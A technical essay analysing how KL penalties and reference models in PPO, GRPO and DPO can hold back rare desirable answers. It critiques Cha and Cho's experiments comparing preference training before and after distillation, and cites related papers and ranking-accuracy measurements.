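PPO subtracts β · k1 from the reward, while GRPO adds β · k3 to the loss instead. Averaged over many samples, k1 and k3 both give the correct KL divergence, which is how GRPO's designers justified choosing k3. But training follows the slope of the penalty, which can be wrong even when the average value is right.

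Liu and colleagues worked out what each choice does. With k3 in the loss, the strength of the pull on an answer is 1 − ref(y)/π(y), where the exact penalty has log(π(y)/ref(y)). The two are nearly equal while the policy is close to the reference. For an answer that has become much more likely than under the reference, the exact pull keeps growing, but GRPO's levels off at 1. The two-answer example shows how much that matters:

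| How the trainer applies the penalty | Pull on B, in units of β, when its probability is 0.5 | Where B ends up at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| k1 subtracted from the reward (PPO) | 13.1 | 0.022 |
| k2 in the loss | 13.1 | 0.022 |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| k1 in the loss | no net pull | close to 1 |

With k3 in the loss, B becomes the usual answer at a β that would have kept it at 2% under PPO. Its probability stops rising at 90% because the pull back towards A grows without limit as A becomes much rarer than under the reference. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that using k3 in the loss gives the slope of a forward-KL penalty applied token by token, which resists dropping what the reference does more than adding something new. GRPO also usually divides each reward by the spread of rewards within the group. For rewards of 0 or 1, this enlarges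 the reward difference relative to the penalty, especially when good answers are rare.

So GRPO with its standard penalty does not inherit the learning trap unchanged, though other implementations of GRPO may still do so. Cha and Cho wrote their own for their experiments with clusters of points, and say only that it includes a KL penalty.

When k1 is used in the loss (the last row of the table), the reference model drops out of the penalty's slope altogether, and what remains averages to zero. Raising β therefore adds only noise. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, its training curves were almost the same as with no penalty. This could easily mislead someone looking for a learning trap, because varying β would seem to show that the reference model makes no difference.

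Shah and colleagues compared the versions by training two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Putting k1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and subtracting k3 from the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. PPO's version and GRPO's version both trained stably, and PPO's did better. At β = 0.05, Qwen solved 64.0% of 500 test problems with PPO's version and 61.3% with GRPO's, while Llama solved 48.1% with PPO's and 41.9% with GRPO's.

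If the exact penalty had been holding back valuable rare answers in these runs, GRPO's weaker pull should have been an advantage, but it wasn't. However, the comparison is a weak test of the trap because correct answers were not rare. Before training, Qwen solved between 26% and 43% of the test problems, depending on the prompt format, and Llama solved about 33%.

### The reference model as a prior

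Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the tilted optimum as an instance of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The reference model is the prior (the belief before the evidence), the factor exp(r(y)/β) acts as the evidence, and the tilted optimum is the posterior (the revised belief). In the two-answer example, the prior odds on B are one to a million. At β = 0.1, the evidence multiplies these odds by 22,000, raising them to about 1 to 45. Halving β squares this multiplier, and the odds become 485 to 1.

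On this reading, enough evidence can raise a tiny prior, but none can raise a prior of exactly zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that when the reference gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward that moves the optimum to a chosen target distribution. Each answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its target probability to its reference probability. To get B from one in a million to exactly one half, the reward gap between B and A has to be 13.8β. With a low-recall reference, recovering a behaviour therefore takes a larger reward gap, which anyone with access to the reference can calculate in advance.

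Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The target distribution may be a poor description of what people want, or it may be a good one that the training run fails to reach. At β = 0.1 in the two-answer example, the target itself gives B only a 2% probability, and unlimited sampling and computing power would not change that. At β = 0.05 the target is fine, but a run that never produces B has failed to reach it.

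The Bayesian reading describes the mathematics well but doesn't justify any particular β. A developer picks β and so decides how strong the evidence is, which the data would determine in ordinary inference. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little help with such choices. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains the same equivalence less technically and adds that, in practice, an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early.

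Calling the reference model a "prior" can also make it look better founded than it is. A low prior normally expresses a judgment that something is unlikely to be right. A distilled reference may give B a low probability only because its developer sampled the teacher at a temperature of 0.8, yet the penalty on B is just as large as if there were a good reason to avoid it.

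## The learning trap in DPO

The reference model enters DPO's loss only through the reference margin, a fixed number for each pair, and not through a penalty on single answers. Cha and Cho argue that this number can almost stop learning on pairs that contain a lost answer. The slope of the loss shows when this happens.

### How hard each pair pushes

Call the amount by which the policy margin exceeds the reference margin the pair's gain. The DPO loss is then −log σ(β · gain), and its slope is

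> slope of the loss with respect to the policy margin = −β · σ( −β · gain )

The gradient weight is the factor σ(−β · gain) = σ(−β · (policy margin − reference margin)), which lies between 0 and 1. Each pair's gradient pushes that pair's policy margin up, and the weight scales the push. The weight is also the probability, under DPO's implied rewards, of the opposite of the recorded verdict, so a pair whose verdict the model already predicts with 95% confidence has a weight of 0.05. A pair's weight can be calculated from its loss as 1 − exp(−loss).

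Cha and Cho consider a pair whose winner is very unlikely under the reference model and whose loser is not. The reference margin is then far below zero, so even if the policy gives both answers about the same probability, the gain is large and the weight is close to zero. They call this gradient starvation and conclude that pairs with missing or rare answers get negligible updates.

The arithmetic is right, but a policy that gives the two answers equal probability has already made up the whole deficit, the number of nats by which the reference favours the loser. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference has the same margin as the reference on every pair, so its gain is zero and its weight is one half, whether the reference favours the winner by 50 nats or the loser by 50. The policy in the pipeline that Cha and Cho criticise starts this way, so no pair's weight is close to zero at the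 first step.

The weight depends only on the gain, so two pairs with the same gain get the same weight whichever answer the reference prefers. A pessimistic pair, in which the reference favours the loser, needs a larger gain before the policy ranks it correctly, and its weight shrinks as the gain grows.

### The signal fades on the way

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this fading "premature satisfaction". In its example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin has risen to −1. This gain of 2 has cut the weight from 0.5 to 0.119, although the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. Without the reference margin, the weight would be 0.73.

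The example depends heavily on β. At β = 0.1, the same margins give a weight of 0.45, hardly less than at the start. (Yuan and colleagues define β as the inverse of the penalty coefficient, but in the derivation of DPO it is the coefficient itself.)

The two-answer example makes an extreme pair. B is the winner, A is the loser, and the reference margin is −13.8.

| Probability of B under the policy | Gain in nats | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.7 |
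|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (start) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.00001 | 2.3 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.33 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 0.28 | 0.0016 |
| 0.5 (tie) | 13.8 | 0.20 | 0.00006 |

At β = 0.1, the pair still has 40% of its original weight when the policy reaches a tie. At β = 0.7, the value Cha and Cho used in their language-model runs, the pair has lost two thirds of its weight by the time B's probability reaches one in 100,000, and almost all of it by the tie. Gradient starvation therefore occurs at large values of β, but it begins partway through training.

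Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, observed this sequence in training. They made deliberately bad reference models by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected answers, then ran DPO from each of them. At the start, there were no pairs on which the policy had beaten its reference but still ranked the answers wrongly. The share of such pairs then rose, and fell again as some of them crossed into the correct order. Yang and colleagues report that many others got stuck just below a tie, and attribute this to a gradient that vanishes as the policy margin approaches zero. But as the margin approaches zero, the weight approaches σ(−β · deficit), which is 0.20 rather than zero for B at β = 0.1, and it keeps falling smoothly after the tie.

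Whether the fading comes too early depends on what DPO is supposed to achieve. At β = 1, a gain of 2 corresponds to a reward difference of 2, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that the preferred answer wins 88% of comparisons. If 88% of people do prefer that answer, the policy is already at its tilted optimum for this pair, even though it still gives the preferred answer less often than the other one. A developer who wants the preferred answer to be the more frequent one will still consider this a failure.

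### Policies that start away from the reference

The weight is tiny from the first step only if the policy starts out much more likely than its reference to give B. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the policy on examples of B until it gives B half the time, but keeps the older model as the reference. DPO then starts in the last row of the table. At β = 0.7, pairs in which B wins have practically no effect, and the policy stays roughly where fine-tuning left it.

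In the same situation, PPO's penalty could lower B's probability again. A DPO pair with B as the winner never does that directly. But if a few annotators preferred A, the two answers swap roles in their pairs, so the gain is −13.8 and the weight is 0.99994. One such pair carries as much weight as about 16,000 pairs in which B wins. A small minority of these pairs would therefore lower B's probability again, much as PPO's penalty would.

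### How low the loss has to go

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, a paper that Cho co-authored, asked how far the loss on a pair must fall before the policy ranks it correctly. At a tie, the gain equals the deficit. The loss falls as the policy margin rises, so the policy gives the winner at least as much probability as the loser exactly when

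> loss ≤ −log σ( β · deficit )

With β = 0.1, B becomes as likely as A when the loss has fallen from its initial 0.69 to 0.22. With β = 0.7, the loss has to fall to 0.00006.

DPO can correct a mild ranking error in the reference when the answers are short and β is small. If the reference favours the rejected answer by 2 nats, the loss at β = 0.1 only has to fall from 0.69 to 0.60 to correct the order. For such pairs, Chen and colleagues' conclusion that even mild errors can make correction virtually impossible is too strong. But the reference can favour the rejected answer by much more when the texts are long. In the Llama-3 preference data that Yang and colleagues examined, the reference margins have a standard deviation of 47 nats. Correcting an error of that size requires a loss of about 0.009 at β = 0.1.

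The average loss is therefore a poor guide to how many pairs the policy ranks correctly. At β = 0.1, a loss of 0.3 corresponds to a gain of 10.5 nats. That is enough to correct the ranking of a pair with a deficit of 10 nats, but not the ranking of A and B.

A pair can stay in the wrong order for reasons other than a faint gradient. Chen and colleagues list some of the hardest pairs for Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, from a public set of conversations collected by Anthropic. In one, the annotator preferred a long paragraph of advice about VPN services to the reply "You're welcome." The reference model's log-probability for the short reply is 457.6 nats higher, no doubt largely because each extra token makes a text less likely.

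After DPO, the average loss on this pair over three runs was 3.05, far above the initial 0.69, so the policy's margin for the preferred answer had fallen below the reference's. A loss of 3.05 corresponds to a weight of about 0.95, close to the maximum. The pair was therefore pushing the policy strongly in the right direction, but updates from other pairs were presumably pushing harder the other way. The next two pairs in the list had losses of 2.2 and 0.95, also above the starting value. Premature satisfaction cannot explain these cases, because it only begins once the policy's margin exceeds the reference's.

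### How long a pair takes

A low target for the loss would not matter if training reached it quickly. The simplest policy, with one adjustable score per answer, allows an estimate. Its policy margin is the difference between the scores of B and A. Each step raises B's score by the learning rate times β times the weight, and lowers A's score by the same amount. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, the number needed to get from the start to a tie is

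> steps ≈ ( deficit/β + (exp(β · deficit) − 1)/β² ) / (2 · learning rate)

The first term grows in proportion to the deficit. The second comes from the fading weight, and once β times the deficit is well above 1, it takes over and the training time grows roughly as exp(β · deficit). Deleting the reference margin while keeping β removes the exponential, because the weight then stays above one half until the tie. With a learning rate of 1, the numbers are:

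| Reference probability of B | β | Steps to a tie | Steps without the reference margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 0.1 | 220 | 110 |
| one in a million | 0.7 | 16,000 | 11 |
| one in a billion | 0.1 | 450 | 150 |
| one in a billion | 0.7 | 2 million | 16 |

Every training pair here includes B, so the sampling trap has no effect, and the difference between the last two columns is due to the learning trap alone. At β = 0.1, the reference margin makes training take two or three times as long. At β = 0.7, training takes about 1,500 times as long for the one-in-a-million answer and more than 100,000 times as long for the one-in-a-billion answer.

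Even 16,000 steps is far fewer than the 500,000 the same policy needed when it had to find B by sampling. The preference pair supplies B, so the DPO gradient is not multiplied by B's current probability.

Lowering β helps only up to a point, because β also multiplies the size of every step. At β = 0.01 the weight hardly fades, but B needs about 1,400 steps. For a one-in-a-million answer, learning is fastest at a β of around 0.15, where it takes about 200 steps.

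These counts do not carry over to a real language model. One update to a network changes the probabilities of hundreds of tokens at once, so the log-probability of a long answer can move by many nats per step. Common optimisers, including the RMSProp that Chen and colleagues used, also rescale updates by the recent size of the gradient, so a pair's weight relative to the other pairs matters more than its absolute weight.

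The exponential growth still matters because DPO runs are short. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for a single pass through the data. They trained two smaller models for five passes, but most of those runs had their lowest validation loss after the first pass. With so few passes, a developer may not be able to tell a pair whose order the model is learning slowly from one whose order it will never learn.

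### When more training does not help

Some pairs do have a limit that no amount of training can overcome. Suppose a share α of raters prefer B and the rest prefer A, and the data contain both verdicts in those proportions. Pairs in which B wins push the margin up with a weight of σ(−β · gain), and pairs in which A wins push it down with a weight of σ(β · gain). The two balance when

> α · σ( −β · gain ) = (1 − α) · σ( β · gain )

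This holds when σ(β · gain) equals α, which gives the optimal margin:

> optimal policy margin = reference margin + log( α / (1 − α) ) / β

Chen and colleagues prove this formula for both DPO and the older method that uses a reward model. The formula is the same tilted optimum as before, because under the Bradley-Terry model log(α/(1 − α)) is the reward difference between the two answers.

If 90% of raters prefer B, the reward difference is 2.2. At β = 0.1, this adds 22 nats to the reference margin of −13.8, so the optimal margin is +8.2 and the policy gives B more than 99.9% of the time. At β = 0.7, it adds only 3.1 nats, which raises B's probability from one in a million to about 23 in a million. Neither longer training nor more verdicts in the same proportions would raise it further.

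The order flips at β = 0.16. The share of raters who must prefer B for it to overtake A rises with β, from about 80% at β = 0.1 to more than 99.99% at β = 0.7.

If every verdict favours B, the optimal margin is infinite, and the policy eventually ranks the pair correctly at any β, though perhaps only after an impractically long time. IPO, a related method, instead uses a loss that sets the same finite target gain for every pair. Chen and colleagues show that a pair whose deficit exceeds this target therefore stays in the wrong order even when IPO reaches zero loss.

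Preference data often look unanimous only because of how people collected them. Chen and colleagues point out that most data sets use a single rater or publish only the majority verdict, and warn against mistaking one recorded vote for real agreement. If 60% of people prefer answer B but the data contain only one verdict, for B, DPO trains as if everyone agreed. Nothing then limits how strongly it favours B on that pair, and with enough steps it goes past the optimum for people's actual preferences. Similar prompts with opposite verdicts can partly restore the limit, because a network that cannot distinguish the prompts has to fit a compromise between the verdicts.

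When Chen and colleagues calculated optimal margins for pairs on which all four raters agreed, they replaced the zero share of dissenters with 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero. This limits the reward difference to about 6.9, when it would otherwise be infinite. At β = 0.1 that would overcome a deficit of 69 nats, but at β = 0.7 only 9.9 nats, which is too little for B.

### Does DPO need a reference that ranks well?

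Yang and colleagues (ICML 2026) make a more fundamental criticism. Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the recipe with a reward model and a penalty. Yang and colleagues claim that the two are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred answer the higher probability in every pair. For B, this requires β to be below 0.072, the value at which the tilted optimum switches from A to B.

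The two-answer example shows that the derivation of DPO does not need this premise at the step that puts the tilted optimum into the Bradley-Terry formula, although Yang and colleagues say in their main text that it does. At β = 0.1, the tilted optimum gives B a probability of only 0.022, so the premise fails. The optimum's margin is −3.8, but its gain over the reference is 10, and β times the gain is 1, which is exactly the reward difference. The formula therefore gives σ(1), or 73%, the correct probability that a person prefers B. The substitution requires only that the gain has the right size, and the gain can be positive while the margin is negative. Yang and colleagues accept in their appendix that the substitution holds whatever the sign of the margin, and say there that the premise is needed for the two objectives to be equivalent.

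Their proof of that claim has a gap. To show that the objectives differ when the condition fails, they take the RLHF optimum, raise the margin of the offending pair slightly, and show that the DPO loss falls. But they count only verdicts in favour of the winner. In that case, raising the margin always lowers the loss, even when the condition holds. For example, at β = 0.05 the RLHF optimum already gives B 99.8% of the time, and raising B further would still reduce the DPO loss. The same argument would prove that DPO and RLHF never agree, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

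The other half of the claim, that the objectives agree when the condition holds, is correct only if the verdicts occur in their true proportions. In that case, Chen and colleagues' formula gives DPO and RLHF the same optimal margin at every β, even where the optimum ranks the pair wrongly. With one-sided verdicts, DPO's optimal margin is infinite, while a fixed reward model with finite scores gives RLHF a finite one. So the verdicts in the data, not the reference model's ranking, determine whether the two methods agree.

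Yang and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that the DPO loss can keep falling while the policy still prefers the rejected answer. They acknowledge in an appendix that when their condition fails, RLHF also produces a policy that prefers the rejected answer, and that this is the correct optimum of its objective. They also say that the reference limits what a policy can learn in the whole KL-regularised framework, which DPO shares.

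They object that the failure is hard to see in DPO. In RLHF, they argue, a developer can trace a wrong preference to an overly strong penalty or an inaccurate reward model and adjust either, but in DPO the loss curve does not reveal the problem. The usual measurements can indeed miss it. Chen and colleagues distinguish ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the winner at least as much probability as the loser, from reward accuracy, the share in which the policy has a positive gain. Reward accuracy counts a rise in B's probability from one in a million to two in a million as a success. But a developer can easily detect the failure by recording how often the policy's log-probability is higher for the winner than for the loser, since DPO already computes both at every step.

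### Answers that occur in no pair

If a desirable answer C is not in any of the preference pairs, the DPO loss has no term for it, and C's probability can rise or fall.

Suppose the policy gives A a probability of 90%, and B and C 5% each. Training on a pair in which B beats A raises B's score by 1 and lowers A's by 1, while C's score stays the same. After renormalising, C's probability rises from 5% to 9.7%, because A loses more probability than B gains. If A beats B instead, A's score rises by 1 and B's falls by 1, which reduces C's probability from 5% to 2.0%. C's probability changes in both cases even though neither comparison includes C. In a neural network, C's own score would change too.

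Even a perfect margin on every pair doesn't determine how much total probability the policy gives the two answers. A margin of +8 makes the winner about 3,000 times as likely as the loser, but together they might have almost all of the policy's probability or almost none. To get from margins to a whole policy, Yang and colleagues also require that the pairs for each prompt link the answers into a connected network of comparisons. They expect data sets with reasonable coverage to meet this condition, but when a prompt has only one pair, that pair links just two of the countless answers a language model can give.

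DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, and Chen and colleagues see a risk that the lost probability may go to undesirable texts. RLHF has some protection against this. If C becomes common, the policy will sample it, the reward model will score it, and the penalty will compare it with the reference, none of which happens in DPO with a fixed data set.

If a lost behaviour appears in no pair, the gradient weight is irrelevant because there is no update for it to scale. Changing β or the reference margin would not give DPO direct evidence in favour of C unless someone first added C to the data.

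## Experiments that compare aligning before and after distillation

Cha and Cho tested their argument by producing the same kind of small model in two ways. For align-first, they ran preference training on a larger model and then distilled it into the small one. For distil-first, they distilled the larger model and then ran preference training on the small one. They compared the two first on points on a plane, where lost behaviours are easy to see, and then on small language models. The align-first models earned more reward in both experiments, but it is much less clear how much of that advantage comes from the reference model.

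### Eight clusters and one target

In the first experiment, the true data form eight round clusters of equal weight in a three-by-three grid with the middle position empty. The target is the corner cluster centred at (1.5, −1.5). If the grid is centred on zero, neighbouring clusters are 1.5 apart, and the points in each cluster scatter by about 0.22 in each direction.

The larger model is a mixture of six Gaussians fitted to samples from the eight clusters, so it already has too few to give each cluster its own. The distilled model has four Gaussians, or three in a harder version. Before sampling from the larger model, Cha and Cho sharpened its weights by raising them to the power 1.25. This is a mild change, because a Gaussian twice as heavy as another becomes 2.4 times as heavy, so most of the lost coverage probably comes from having fewer Gaussians rather than from the sharpening.

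The reward depends only on how close a point is to the target:

> reward = 10 · exp( −2 · squared distance from the target's centre )

Points from the target cluster score about 8.3 on average, points from the two adjacent clusters about 0.2, and points from the other five almost zero. A model that matched the true data perfectly would average about 1.1.

This reward has a slope, unlike the one in the two-answer example. A Gaussian on an adjacent cluster gets slightly more reward by shifting toward the target, so a model can reach the target gradually even if it has never sampled it. At the far clusters, the slope is too small for PPO to use. DPO still gets a direction there, because the oracle that labels its pairs always prefers the point with the higher reward, however small the difference. A language model that never refuses politely, for example, may get no such signal from its other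 answers.

Cha and Cho trained models with PPO, GRPO, on-policy DPO, which draws fresh pairs from the current policy at every iteration, and off-policy DPO, which uses a fixed set of pairs. They varied β at a fixed training length, then varied the length with β fixed at 1, and ran every setting with 20 random seeds. For each final model they measured average reward, overall recall, and target precision, which is how well the model's samples fit the target cluster.

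### What happened on the plane

Before preference training, the six-Gaussian reference model had a slightly higher average reward than the three-Gaussian one and produced more than twice as many samples close to the maximum reward. Cha and Cho call these differences modest and argue that preference training amplifies them.

With PPO, the align-first models earned more reward and fitted the target better at nearly every β, and their results varied much less between seeds. When β was 0.5 or lower, the align-first models reached the target and kept a high average recall, while the distil-first models often stopped improving early with few samples on the target. With three Gaussians instead of four, the distil-first runs were even less stable and frequently lost the target altogether.

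At β of 1 or more, the distil-first models sometimes had higher overall recall, but their target precision collapsed. Cha and Cho call this "misleading recall" and say that the models spread their probability indiscriminately. A simpler explanation is that a strong penalty keeps a policy close to its reference, so a distilled model that has barely changed still covers what it covered before. An align-first model that has moved onto the target loses some of the other clusters.

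Longer training didn't close the gap. At β = 1, the reward of the distil-first models levelled off quickly, whereas the align-first models reached high rewards after few iterations. Cha and Cho conclude that the bottleneck is the initial model's coverage, not the training budget. A learning trap could produce this plateau, since a policy stops improving once it reaches its tilted optimum. But a Gaussian in a region where the reward is flat would also stop improving, with or without a penalty. Cha and Cho varied the training length only at β = 1, so we can't tell from these runs which explanation is correct.

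The other methods gave much the same picture, with one interesting exception:

| Method | Reward and target precision | Variation between seeds | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | align-first higher | align-first much lower | distil-first sometimes higher at large β |
| GRPO | align-first higher | align-first much lower | distil-first sometimes higher, but unstable |
| On-policy DPO | align-first higher | align-first lower | no consistent advantage reported |
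| Off-policy DPO | align-first higher in nearly all settings | about equal | align-first higher throughout |

Off-policy DPO made the two orders about equally stable, partly because the align-first runs became less stable. Cha and Cho suggest that fixed pairs gave the poorly initialised models a steadier signal. The distil-first runs used the same kind of anchor in both versions of DPO, so the anchor alone is unlikely to explain why on-policy runs varied so much more. The points the policy sampled itself are a more likely cause.

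Cha and Cho take the agreement between methods as evidence that the low-recall reference is at fault. However, every distil-first run also started from a small model and trained a small model, whichever method it used, so these factors could explain the agreement equally well.

### When could the penalty have caused the gap?

The tilted optimum gives a rough idea of the effect the penalty could have had here, if the published reward is taken at face value. If the reference gives the target cluster one eighth of its probability, as the true data do, the optimum at β = 1 gives the target 99.9%. With half as much reference probability on the target, the optimum still gives it 99.8%, and with a hundredth as much, about 90%. A distilled model that still produces the target, but less often, therefore faces hardly any learning trap at this β.

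A distilled model with no Gaussian on the target is in a very different position. Suppose its nearest Gaussian sits on an adjacent cluster and is as narrow as that cluster. The density at the target's centre is then 22.5 nats below the density at the Gaussian's own centre. At β = 1, the maximum reward can make up only 10 nats, so the optimum stays near the adjacent cluster. At β = 0.5, about two thirds of that Gaussian's probability moves to an area roughly 0.4 from the target's centre. If the nearest Gaussian is 3 units away, the deficit is 90 nats and β would have to be far smaller. (Wider Gaussians would have smaller deficits.)

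The modest starting gap of "more than double", averaged over many seeds, may well combine distilled models that kept the target with others that lost it completely. The wide spread of the distil-first results suggests this. It would be easy to check by plotting each run's final reward against the probability its reference model assigned to the target. If the failures are concentrated in the runs that lost the target, a learning trap at β = 1 is quite plausible.

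The policy also almost never samples the target in those runs, so the sampling trap would be at its worst there too. The best evidence that the penalty isn't the only cause comes from small β, where the penalty is weak. If distil-first models still stop short of the target at a β far below 0.5, the cause is more likely to be what they sample or how few Gaussians they have.

### The same comparison with small language models

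The second experiment uses the SmolLM2 models from the earlier work on distillation. Cha and Cho again treated the 1.7-billion-parameter model as the truth and used four models in all:

| Role | Size | Trained on texts from |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.7 billion | its original pretraining data |
| High-recall reference | 360 million | the truth, at temperature 1.0 |
| Low-recall reference | 135 million | the 360-million model, at temperature 0.95 |
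| Oracle that defines the target | 135 million | the 360-million model, at temperature 0.8 |

As before, every text begins with "The". For PPO, the reward depends on how predictable the oracle finds the rest of the text:

> base reward = 10 · exp( −0.5 · average of −log oracle(token) )

To stop the policy from raising its reward with repetitive text, Cha and Cho lower the reward by one point for every point the base reward rises above 8.46. They chose this threshold because 90% of the oracle's own texts score below it. A perfectly predictable text therefore ends up with a reward of 6.93.

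In the DPO experiment, the oracle prefers whichever of two texts it assigns the higher likelihood, without this fold, so PPO and DPO were trained towards slightly different targets.

All runs used β = 0.7, texts of up to 128 tokens, and three seeds. The DPO runs were on-policy, with 64 new pairs in each of 2,000 rounds. After the final distillation, the align-first model had the same 135 million parameters as the distil-first one.

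With PPO, the align-first model beat the distil-first model on reward, target precision and overall recall, and its results were more stable. The 360-million-parameter model also beat the distil-first model on reward and precision before distillation. Cha and Cho take this as a sign that the trap is severe, though a model with almost three times as many parameters would probably learn more from the same reward anyway.

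With DPO, the align-first model again had higher reward and precision and varied less, but the distil-first model had marginally higher overall recall. Cha and Cho attribute this to the final distillation, which trades recall for precision, and note that developers can adjust the trade-off with the distillation temperature. Their explanation is reasonable, and their earlier paper even presents this trade-off as a benefit for instruction tuning, where the quality of the text matters more than its variety. But the align-first model's advantage in this test is not higher overall recall.

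Early stopping makes the comparison harder to interpret. The PPO checkpoints come from before the policy collapsed. DPO eventually collapsed too, and Cha and Cho picked the DPO checkpoint with the largest reward gap between preferred and rejected texts.

This was a sensible way to avoid rewarding collapse. However, a small model that collapsed sooner in PPO would get an earlier checkpoint with a lower reward. It would then seem unable to learn the target when in fact it had learned it too narrowly. A learning trap should hold the reward down however long training lasts. Full reward curves for both orders, with and without the penalty, would help to distinguish early collapse from a learning trap.

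### Was the target a rare behaviour?

The first version of the paper is about "rare yet desirable" behaviours that distillation prunes. It is doubtful that the language-model experiment contained one.

Cha and Cho chose an oracle that had learned from texts sampled at a temperature of 0.8, because low-temperature distillation concentrates a model on high-probability text. If the reward formula averages the log-probability over tokens, as the size of the rewards implies, the highest reward goes to highly predictable text, whose tokens have a typical probability of 72% under the oracle.

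Predictable text can still be rare in a sample. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, yet that sequence turns up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Similarly, a language model sampling at temperature 1.0 may seldom produce a long text made up almost entirely of its most probable tokens. So the target may have been uncommon in the training samples after all.

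But distillation at a temperature of 0.95 should make such texts more common, because it also shifts probability toward likely tokens. Cha and Cho's earlier finding that distillation raises precision and lowers recall supports this. Distillation had therefore probably moved the low-recall reference toward the target, while the high-recall reference had not been sharpened.

If so, the distil-first model did worse even though distillation had made its reference more likely to produce the desired kind of text. A shortage of that text under the reference would then be a poor explanation. More plausible explanations would be the distil-first model's smaller size during preference training, or the effect of the different checkpoint rule on a model that collapses early. Cha and Cho could settle this by measuring how often each reference produces high-reward texts before training, as they did for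 the Gaussians.

A better test would reward a behaviour, such as a particular style or topic, that the 360-million-parameter model shows occasionally and the distilled model almost never shows. Cha and Cho's revised abstract describes no new experiments, but it refers to target capabilities instead of rare behaviours. This wording fits the Gaussian runs in which the target disappeared. Like the earlier wording, it fits the SmolLM2 experiment poorly, because the low-temperature target there is close to what distillation keeps.

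Cha and Cho name three limitations. Their language models are small, and they say that the work should be repeated on models of around 70 billion parameters, where distillation may reduce coverage less or training may behave differently. Their oracle gives noise-free preferences, unlike human raters. They also use only one generic prompt, and the wider range of requests that users make could make the trap worse or milder.

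### Five differences at once

The two orders differ in much more than the anchor:

| | Align first | Distil first |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | larger model | distilled model |
| Starting policy | larger model | distilled model |
| Source of the answers | larger model | distilled model |
| Size during preference training | six Gaussians, or 360 million parameters | three or four Gaussians, or 135 million parameters |
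| Last step | distillation | preference training |

The learning trap concerns only the first row. The sampling trap concerns the second and third, and neither trap covers the last two.

Model size matters even if both models can represent the target equally well. The align-first models have the same final size as the distil-first models and score higher, so the distil-first models weren't too small to represent a good solution. But small models may still be worse at finding that solution from rewards. A policy with six Gaussians has more chances to start near the target, and it can move one Gaussian there without abandoning half of what it covers.

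The align-first student also has an easier way to learn the target, because it imitates plenty of examples from a larger model that has already found it. The distil-first model has to learn from rewards or preferences on its own samples. As the earlier comparison of the two kinds of training showed, imitation can be many orders of magnitude faster when an answer is rare.

The last step can raise target precision on its own. Suppose the aligned six-Gaussian model gives the target 60% of its probability and each of the five other clusters 8%. Sharpening these weights, by raising them to the power 1.25 and renormalising, lifts the target to 71% before the student has learned anything. In the distil-first order, the same sharpening comes before preference training, when the target has no such lead, so it may well reduce the target's probability. A fair comparison would require distilling the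 distil-first model a second time, into another model of the same size and with the same sharpening.

Even so, aligning before distillation produced better small models here. The experiments do not show whether distilling first and changing only the anchor would have given the same benefit.

### The missing control

To isolate the learning trap, an experimenter has to keep the starting policy and the data fixed and change only the reference model. Off-policy DPO is well suited to this because it trains on a fixed set of pairs. Two runs would start from the distilled model and use the same pairs, which should include plenty of good answers. One run would use the distilled model as the reference, and the other would use the larger model. The runs would then differ only in the reference margin of each pair, which the experimenter can calculate before training.

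If the run with the larger anchor closes most of the gap to the align-first model, the learning trap is a major cause. If the two runs end up about the same, the gap comes from the starting policy, the source of the answers, the model's size or the final distillation. In the two-dimensional experiment, this control would take very little computing power, and the code already includes both models.

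In PPO, the policy generates its own data, so even if two runs start from the same policy, a different anchor soon changes what the policy samples, and the effects of the traps are mixed again. The larger anchor also pulls the policy toward itself from the start, because the policy no longer begins as a copy of it. This pull could restore some lost clusters even if every answer earned the same reward. A third run with the reward switched off would measure this effect. Two runs at β = 0, one aligned before distillation and one after, would show how much of the original gap remains without an anchor.

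The reverse swap is an even sharper test of the theory. It starts from the larger model, which still covers the target, and uses a distilled model that has lost the target as the reference. The starting policy and its early samples are sound, and the model is large enough. In the Gaussian runs where the distilled model has no coverage near the target, PPO at β = 1 should push the policy away from the target despite the reward of up to 10. If it didn't, it would be hard to argue that the reference model held back the distil-first models at that β.

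## How often reference models misrank preference pairs

The reference margin can weaken DPO's push too early only on pessimistic pairs, where the reference model assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer than to the preferred one. Such pairs often make up around half of ordinary preference data. That share alone is weak evidence of learning traps, because a pair is held back substantially only when β times its deficit is large, and a reference model can misrank a pair without having lost any desirable kind of answer.

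### Ranking accuracy on common datasets

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for 14 open models, using 1,000 examples from each of six datasets. Random guessing would score 50% on pairs. The first column of percentages uses the probability of the whole answer, as DPO does. The second uses the average log-probability per token, which removes the direct penalty on longer answers.

| Dataset | Who wrote and judged the answers | Whole answer | Per token |
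|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness, test split | Anthropic's models; crowdworkers | 46–47% | 50–53% |
| Alpaca Farm, validation split | mixed sources; four human raters per pair | 39–42% | 50–56% |
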